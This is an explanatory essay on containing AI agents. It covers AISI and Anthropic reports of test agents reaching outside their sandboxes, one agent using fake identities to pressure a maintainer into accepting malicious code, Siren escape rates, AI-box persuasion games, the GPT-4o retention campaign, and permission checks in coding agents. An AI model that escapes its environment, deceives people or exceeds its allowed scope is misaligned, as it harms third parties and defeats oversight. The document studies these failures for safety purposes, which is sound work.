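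The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a network it knew was open. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like a skilled human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

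In the most serious case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The agents were connected through a public website, as OpenAI's agents had been through the package server.

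Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. These errors don't fully explain what happened, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI discovered its incident much faster than Anthropic discovered its January one, even though AISI's monitoring was not designed for these tests. Traffic leaving a supposedly offline network should be even easier to recognise as a problem, provided someone is monitoring for it.

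Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent testing organisation also disclosed new cases on the day AISI announced its findings.

### Sandboxes with deliberate flaws

By November 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all reported agents going rogue, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). That month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an evaluation in which Claude models received routine tasks inside sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, and something outside each sandbox would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

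A model that reaches outside its environment may only look at what is there. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the four newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Misuse here means doing something that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Two older models had much higher misuse rates, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

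None of the task instructions permitted a model to leave the test network, but some urged it to search thoroughly or stressed that the work was urgent. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that language about searching widely or about permissions may have led models to reach outside.

When the instructions described the sandbox and set out six rules, models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. The newest models then did so in about 2% of cases or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter, Clubic reports. Separately, giving models a tool to report flaws in the sandbox reduced the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

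The prompts in the capture-the-flag exercises described what the models supposedly could not reach, but set no rules about what they must leave alone. Unlike a statement that there is no internet access, a rule against touching systems outside the exercise still gives guidance if the model turns out to have access, though a model may not keep following it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the exercise's scope immediately before a harmful action, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

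Anthropic does not claim that the Siren rates predict behaviour in ordinary use. The possibility of a test came up in the newest models' reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers cannot tell whether the newest models' better behaviour came from suspicion of a test or from their training.

### Why the rates differ so much

About 8% of AISI's runs contained an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic's July review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. This nearly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's tests were, because the runs and the counting methods differed. All of AISI's runs had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes runs in which access was only possible. AISI counted failed attempts to deceive people, while Anthropic counted actual break-ins. Another difference is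 that more than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5.

Even for one model, the result depends heavily on the test:

| Test | What the testers counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internet on | Runs with an unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 21% | no figure |
| Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises | Runs with a severely harmful action | 82% | 33% |
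| Anthropic's simulated coding tasks | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 0% |
| Siren | Scenarios with misuse of something outside | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the simulated coding tasks, even though it could not finish the software, data and system-maintenance work without doing so. Two months later, it misused something outside the sandbox in about one Siren scenario in eight. An operator who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model would stay inside a flawed sandbox. Mythos 5 behaved worse than Mythos 5.1 in all of these tests, but an operator could not apply any of the measured rates to a different environment.

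### The chance that every environment is closed

If engineers build $n$ test environments and independently have a probability $p$ of accidentally leaving each one open, the probability that all of them are closed is $(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for a series of test runs without an exploit. With $p = 1/1000$, this is about 37% for 1,000 environments and about 0.7% for 5,000. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 are closed, the engineers would need an error rate of about one in 20,000.

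Each change to an environment is another chance for error. If engineers reconfigure a hundred environments ten times each, they have the same 1,000 chances to make a mistake. If each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening something, the probability that they make no such mistake is again 37%.

When environments share a supplier, their failures are no longer independent. Suppose all 1,000 environments come from one supplier's template, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving them open. The probability that all are closed is then 99.9%, but otherwise all 1,000 are open at once. The average number of open environments is still one, but failures are rarer and much larger than they would be if the environments were independent.

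The four Anthropic incidents all occurred in environments from the same partner. Different machines were online in different exercises, so the errors varied more than a single faulty template would have produced, but they were clearly not independent. If several AI developers buy from one supplier, the same misunderstanding could affect all of them.

A clean record is also less informative when environments share a supplier. A thousand passed inspections are good evidence that errors are rare if the environments were built independently. If they are all copies of one template, the results are closer to a single piece of evidence, because when one copy is closed, the others probably are too. However, one thorough inspection can find a fault that affects every copy, and one repair can fix it.

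### Whether proper isolation would have been enough

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because every attack used a connection that should not have existed. It also supports withholding as a strategy, since the operators had chosen the right thing to withhold and the mistake was in carrying out that decision.

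Operators can act only on what they know about a network, so they have to keep verifying that it is isolated. The January incident shows that at least one environment was open about six months before Anthropic began its review. If someone had asked either company during that time whether the tests were isolated, it would have wrongly said yes, because both companies thought the network was closed.

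Anthropic said in its July report that checking every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since added monitors that halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

In a simple version of such a check, each machine in an exercise, including the targets, would try to contact an outside address before and during every run. Any successful connection would stop the test. This would catch a connection left open by mistake, but not a route that the checking program never tries. Monitoring traffic at the outer edge of the network would cover some of those routes, because it doesn't depend on guessing which route the agent took.

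Anthropic and AISI both want several layers of protection, but Anthropic emphasises that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail, while AISI emphasises that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. AISI's rule is safer for tests on unreleased models, because many of these tests are meant to find out how a model behaves, so operators cannot assume that it will behave well when they design the environment.

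A disconnected test may underestimate what an agent could do for a real attacker. AISI is building controls that permit some connections and block others, and it now requires a reason for allowing any internet access. These controls keep tests more realistic than complete isolation would, but operators then have to check that the blocked connections stay blocked and that an agent cannot misuse the permitted ones.

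## A text-only system and the people who talk to it

A chatbot without tools, a browser or contact with other agents is still connected to the outside world through the people who talk to it. They give it tasks, documents and ideas that its designers never saw. They also act on its answers by running the code, sending the letter or following the advice.

People often need no persuasion to carry out an answer, because someone who asks for a program usually intends to run it. The operators can at least decide beforehand which programs they are willing to run. Preparing for an answer that changes what its reader wants to do is harder, because the reader may then ignore those decisions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regarded the people who question a confined oracle as a weak point, no matter how good its physical barriers are.

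### The AI-box games

Some people told Yudkowsky that a confined AI could never talk them into releasing it, because they could always say no. He proposed a game to test this. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

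Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. Both men let him out. They had agreed on almost no rules except the minimum time and secrecy, so he wrote a fuller set afterwards. Under those rules, the AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real.

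The release also has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper only accepts the plans for an advanced manufacturing device, or allows a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit. These exclusions suit Yudkowsky's aim of testing whether talk alone can change a determined person's mind, as he claimed. But they make the game a poor test of whether an environment is closed, because someone who builds a machine from an AI's plans lets the AI affect the world without deciding to release it.

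Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people who had heard about the first two offered him thousands of dollars to try. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that he won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He suspected that these gatekeepers were curious about the game and did not sincerely believe they could resist a superhuman AI. He says he stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

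Only the players know what Yudkowsky said. The rules forbid either side to reveal anything but the result unless both agree, because he expected people who read a winning argument to insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. He has disclosed only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way". Outsiders therefore can't judge whether his arguments would work on a trained operator guarding a dangerous machine. His gatekeepers knew that a man was typing and that, at least in the first two games, giving in would cost them no more than $20.

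Five games are also too few to estimate how often this kind of persuasion succeeds. Three wins in a random sample of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. These games were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time, chose his opponents and decided when to stop. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other players' reports have the same weakness. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims to have won two games, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat. Players had less reason to write about an uneventful game in which the gatekeeper said no for two hours.

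Both gatekeepers in the first two games had found it hard to imagine anything that would make them give in, but both did. Yudkowsky's explanation is that someone who cannot think of a convincing argument has only searched for one and not found it. A better searcher may find an argument that the gatekeeper missed, which is uncontainability applied to conversation. An operator's confidence that he would never release a system is therefore weak evidence about what the system could get him to do, and this counts against one argument for confinement.

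### Persuasion under controlled conditions

There is now much better evidence on how well AI systems persuade people, though it concerns less dramatic decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. One of the researchers, Summerfield, had criticised the evidence that AI systems scheme.

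In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI model, a human persuader, or a chat about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

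The researchers tried hard to give the human persuaders a fair chance. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The "selected" members of the public were the best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament.

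| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders. No individual human outperformed the AI models' average by more than chance would explain.

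The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed was far more effective, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's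 claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

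These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after four and a half months. However, the charity kept the original donations, and a gatekeeper who is persuaded to release an AI may similarly be unable to put it back if he later changes his mind.

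Hackenburg and colleagues mention other limits. Their participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, they talked to strangers, and a £1 donation is a small decision. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measured ability and do not show how often a model would try to influence anyone unprompted.

The results are far from confirming what Yudkowsky's games seemed to suggest, because moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is easier than making a guard break a rule he has resolved to keep. A guard would also know he was talking to an AI, though earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. An operator should at least not assume that an intelligent, well-prepared person can out-argue a current model, or will notice when the model is wrong.

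### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A commercial chatbot can talk with the same person many times over months, which none of these experiments tested. The best-documented case of such a model affecting what its users did is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and made the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. GPT-4o also handled speech and images, so it was not strictly text-only.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business.

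OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still selected it each day, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026). On a popular service that is still many people, 100,000 for every 100 million users. The same article reports that a petition for the model's return had more than 21,000 signatures. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes some users threatening to cancel their subscriptions and others reportedly writing to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank.

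The campaign continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. On 7 October 2026 a long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could then run the model outside OpenAI's control. The AI player in Yudkowsky's game asks for nearly the same thing, but here people were asking on the model's behalf.

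These accounts don't show that GPT-4o asked its users to defend it or that it aimed to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model intending it. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

Users also had ordinary reasons to object. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Users wrote about the value of long-term interaction with the model, but also about whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. People also complain when a company discontinues a word processor they like. We can't tell from the posts how many of these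 users would have protested over an equally useful but less friendly model, and Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts.

The record shows that a small share of a chatbot's users can make its operator reverse a decision to withdraw it, at least for a time. An operator who relies on being able to switch a system off should recognize that the system's users may make that harder. In this case OpenAI kept control, and the second retirement stood.

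### Why the list of requests stays open

People bring new things into a conversation even when the system never persuades anyone of anything. GPT-4o's users reported using it for creative writing, business ideas, companionship and help in emotional crises, and some treated it as a substitute for a therapist. A designer who tried to list every kind of request would have to keep adding to the list, and a result from research on novelty suggests how fast it might grow.

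Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, examined long records of human activity, including the words in books, the songs people played online, the Wikipedia pages they edited and the tags they attached to web bookmarks. In each record, they counted how many distinct items had appeared after $N$ events. The number followed a pattern called Heaps' law,

$$D(N) \propto N^b, \qquad 0<b<1,$$

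where $D(N)$ is the number of distinct items. Because $b$ is below 1, new items become rarer as the record gets longer, but they never stop. The measured exponents ranged from 0.45 for words in books to 0.78 for bookmark tags.

None of these records contained requests to a chatbot, so any exponent for requests is an assumption. If $b$ were 0.7, ten times as many requests would contain $10^{0.7}$, or about five, times as many kinds. Counting the first request as the first kind gives these figures:

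| Requests so far | Kinds of request seen | Chance that the next request is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 16,000 | 1.1% |
| 10 million | about 79,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 billion | about 2 million | 0.14% |

If a team had catalogued all two million kinds of request in the first billion requests, the next million would still contain about 1,400 new kinds. A service with hundreds of millions of users might receive a million requests within minutes.

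Tria and colleagues explain the pattern with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a possible item, such as a song or, in this case, a kind of request. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with $\rho$ more balls of the same colour, so popular items become more popular. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds $\nu+1$ balls, each of a new colour. This represents how one new thing makes others possible. For example, a user who finds that a chatbot can explain a contract may next ask it to draft a reply to the landlord.

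Heaps' law follows from these rules when repetition outweighs novelty, meaning that $\nu<\rho$. After a large number of draws $t$, the urn contains about $\nu D$ balls whose colours have never come up, and about $\rho t$ balls in total. The chance that the next draw is new is therefore

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \frac{\nu D}{\rho t},$$

and the solution grows as $t^{\nu/\rho}$. With $\nu=7$ and $\rho=10$, for instance, the exponent is 0.7. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, new colours keep arriving at a steady rate. If nobody ever adds a new colour, the count can't exceed the number of colours in the urn at the start.

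Related items in the records also clustered in time. Tria and colleagues randomly shuffled each record and found less clustering in the shuffled versions, as one would expect if one novelty leads to another. This could help operators, because a new kind of request gives them some warning about what may come next.

However, a team that saw nothing new for a month would have very little evidence that its list was complete. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports that new items come in very short runs, while runs of familiar items vary in length by orders of magnitude.

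There are good objections to applying Heaps' law here. Messages have a limited length, so the growth must stop eventually, though as with chess the limit is too distant to matter. The count also depends on how broadly someone defines a "kind" of request. An operator could sort every request into twenty categories and never need another. But a category such as "write a program" includes both a calendar and a computer virus, so knowing the category does little to narrow down the possible effects.

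Most new requests are also harmless. A poem about an unusual breed of dog is exploratory novelty in Taylor's sense, and nobody needs to assess it before the system answers. The law counts against any plan that requires people to list the requests first and then check them all, but it doesn't predict how often a new kind of request is dangerous.

### Ways to narrow the human side

Operators can restrict what people ask, who asks it, how the answers arrive and how many people read them. Each restriction makes the deployment more closed but also has a drawback.

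**Fixed menus.** A bank could offer a chatbot that answers only forty questions about its accounts. Customers could then bring in no new tasks, and would have to ask a person about anything else. But if the system composes its answers freely, each one can still contain anything that text can contain. To prevent this, the bank would have to restrict the answers to a list as well, which would turn the chatbot into a low-bandwidth oracle.

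**Trained questioners.** An organisation could let only its own specialists talk to the system and have them pass on other people's questions. This keeps the range of tasks fairly wide while screening out unsuitable ones, but it is slow and expensive, and staff may not recognise a new kind of unsuitable request. It is uncertain whether training would also protect the staff from persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues coached people to persuade rather than to resist persuasion. They found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Since participants rarely noticed false claims, giving questioners the time and means to check facts would probably be more useful than teaching them to be suspicious.

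**Delaying and shortening answers** is the only one of the four measures with direct experimental support. Limiting the AI to about 50 words every minute and a half removed its advantage over expert humans, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The drawback is that someone who wants a 2,000-word report would wait an hour and receive it in forty pieces.

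A wait between reading an answer and acting on it would give the reader time to check the claims and the effect time to fade. The researchers measured the fading only once, so most of it could have happened in the first day or in the sixth month. Operators could reasonably impose a wait before an irreversible decision, but few people would accept one before something as minor as using a recipe.

Having fewer readers reduces the chance that one will use an answer to do harm. If each reader independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63% with a million readers, but only 0.001% with ten. However, everyone else loses access to the answers. A system can also study and address each reader more easily in a small group, and in Yudkowsky's first two games the AI player succeeded with only one reader.

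Operators can require several readers to agree before anyone acts. If an argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of five people, and the chances are independent, it persuades all five only once in 100,000 attempts. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an argument that convinces one engineer will often convince a colleague with the same training. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could speak privately to each member, but left others to try them. Readers who can discuss what they read and report attempts at manipulation should be safer than a lone gatekeeper. People sometimes refuse, as the software maintainer did when an agent pressured him during AISI's tests.

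### Irreducible for a general assistant

Some AI systems can be designed so that people bring them few or no new options. The cooling-plant controller holds no conversations, and a provability oracle responds to any proposed theorem, however new, with a single bit. Even an unlimited supply of questions does little to open an environment if the answers are short and a simple program can verify them.

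Long answers to fixed questions are more dangerous than short answers to unrestricted ones, because a person can do almost anything with a page of text. Operators who can restrict only the questions or only the answers should therefore usually restrict the answers.

A general assistant has to leave open both what people ask for and how they use what it produces. Its users value it because they can ask for something its makers did not plan for and get back a usable text, program or plan. Each restriction that closes its environment removes some of that value, and together the restrictions turn it into a different product. Calling this openness "irreducible" is therefore too strong for AI systems in general, but accurate for a general assistant. Its operators can still refuse some requests, watch for misuse and slow down the most consequential decisions, but they cannot list everything it will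 do, because that depends partly on what people think to ask.

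## How chatbots were given browsers, code and accounts

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only produce text. Someone who asked it to plan a trip still had to look up the flights and book them. OpenAI could have kept selling a text-only system, but less than four months after the release it started connecting ChatGPT to other services. By 2026 OpenAI and its competitors were selling agents that browse the web, run programs and act in their users' accounts.

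Critics of the withholding strategy say closed environments won't last, because operators gain too much by opening them. The history of chatbots is a good test of that objection, since the companies that made them chose to add each connection.

### From text to actions

OpenAI launched plugins on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). They let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to order groceries through Instacart. OpenAI itself built a web browser plugin and a code interpreter plugin, which ran Python programs that the model wrote. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* said that users had been asking for such tools since ChatGPT came out. A language model's knowledge ends with its training data, and it can only write text, so something else has to carry out any instructions it writes.

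In the announcement, OpenAI also warned that plugins might end up "taking harmful or unintended actions". Testers had found that unprotected ones could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore restricted the plugins and at first gave only a small group of users access. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. Programs ran in a sandbox without internet access, which made them less useful, but OpenAI considered this "the right initial tradeoff".

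Later products dropped some of these limits. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could fill in forms, which the 2023 browser could not do. A user could log in to a website and let Operator continue in their account. In July 2025 OpenAI combined these abilities with other tools in ChatGPT agent.

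Customers wanted only some of the connections that companies offered. The programmer Simon Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but found no lasting use for any outside company's plugin (Willison, 2023). He quoted another writer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. OpenAI later discontinued plugins, while browsing and running code became standard features of AI assistants. The tools that lasted were the general ones, which give a chatbot the most options, whereas a connection to one grocery shop would have been fairly easy to limit.

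The shift from chatting to using tools has gone furthest in coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes programs, runs commands and changes files on its user's computer. In a study of use up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

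### The dispute over tool AI

People were arguing about whether AI would develop this way long before ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) makes the best-known case for AI that only advises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was assessing the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example of such a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result itself.

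Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool, because nearly all software does. He distinguished this from an oracle, which writers at the time usually described as a goal-driven agent that its builders had trapped in a box. A tool would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could display what it needed and why. People could later let it skip particular steps of human review once they found that those steps worked as intended.

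The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied in 2016 that tools would lose to agents in the market. Part of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one step becomes faster. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a task takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{s}} < \frac{1}{h}.$$

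If people account for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the output. Suppose an AI works for ten minutes and a person then checks the result for one minute. Removing the check would raise output by only 10%. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes six seconds, and removing the same check would make the task 11 times faster. Keeping a person involved therefore slows the task by a larger factor as the AI gets faster.

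Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can answer questions better because it can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which outside tools to use. It can also behave as a tool AI whenever acting would not help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well at any task. This comparison covers only task performance. The agent's extra options may include harmful ones that improve its score.

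*Tools want to become agents* suggests that an AI used as a tool could recommend being made an agent. In its example, someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal. The most capable resource available to that person may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also worried that if several groups compete to build an advanced AI, those that skip precautions gain an advantage over those that take them. Karnofsky had heard a similar objection, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that this was a reason for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

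The first version of ChatGPT was close to what Karnofsky expected, because it wrote text that people could use or ignore. But the separation between calculating and acting, which he valued for safety, also made agents easy to build, because developers could connect an existing model to a program that carried out the instructions it wrote.

Gwern correctly predicted that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise explains that companies are building them because it makes business sense and users want them. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed, since OpenAI's text-only model reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad without tools, which shows that a system can solve hard problems without acting on anything while it works. Companies also removed review steps gradually,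 much as Karnofsky proposed, though often because people had stopped paying attention.

### Who checks the agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. This made it rather like Karnofsky's tool, because the model proposed each action and a person decided whether to allow it.

Anthropic studied how people used this power in early 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without individual approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that experienced users let the agent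 proceed alone but stepped in when something looked unusual.

Half of the agent's turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concluded that people were still giving models less freedom than the models could handle. According to the study's text, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the default setting required approvals, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had.

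Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

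To compare this check with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The researchers then ran the same commands through auto mode. Its published totals imply these results:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

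The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful with practice, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about a mistake than an ordinary user would. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But the 97% approval rate in real use makes it unlikely that most users study every request. The automated check also misses some dangerous commands. If an agent attempts ten, and the check has an independent 89% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%.

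Auto mode has prevented some real mistakes. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so differences between them or their projects could explain part of the gap.

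Removing approval requests also appears to make people more productive. Anthropic found that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If the whole increase came from not waiting for approval, waiting had taken up a fifth of working time. However, the teams that adopted auto mode may have differed from the others in other ways.

Another way to avoid the requests is to put the agent in a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approach "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. Users who don't want to do that can switch the checks off. Because the sandbox takes more work, both the programmers who use the product and the company that sells it face pressure to choose the more open option.

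McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Companies may be adopting agents because they expect later gains or fear falling behind, and either motive is enough to make them open an AI system's environment. The survey gives some support to Gwern's claim that companies would prefer agents, but much less to the claim that agents have already made those companies more profitable.

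### What the pauses in 2026 cost

Developers can also close an environment after opening it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that could work on difficult problems for long periods, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused employees' access because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

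In one case, the model found many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI later restored limited access with new, deliberately cautious controls, then adjusted them to interrupt the model less often.

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to impose a broader halt in its research clusters, where it stopped running frontier models on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately.

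Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, giving priority to safety research.

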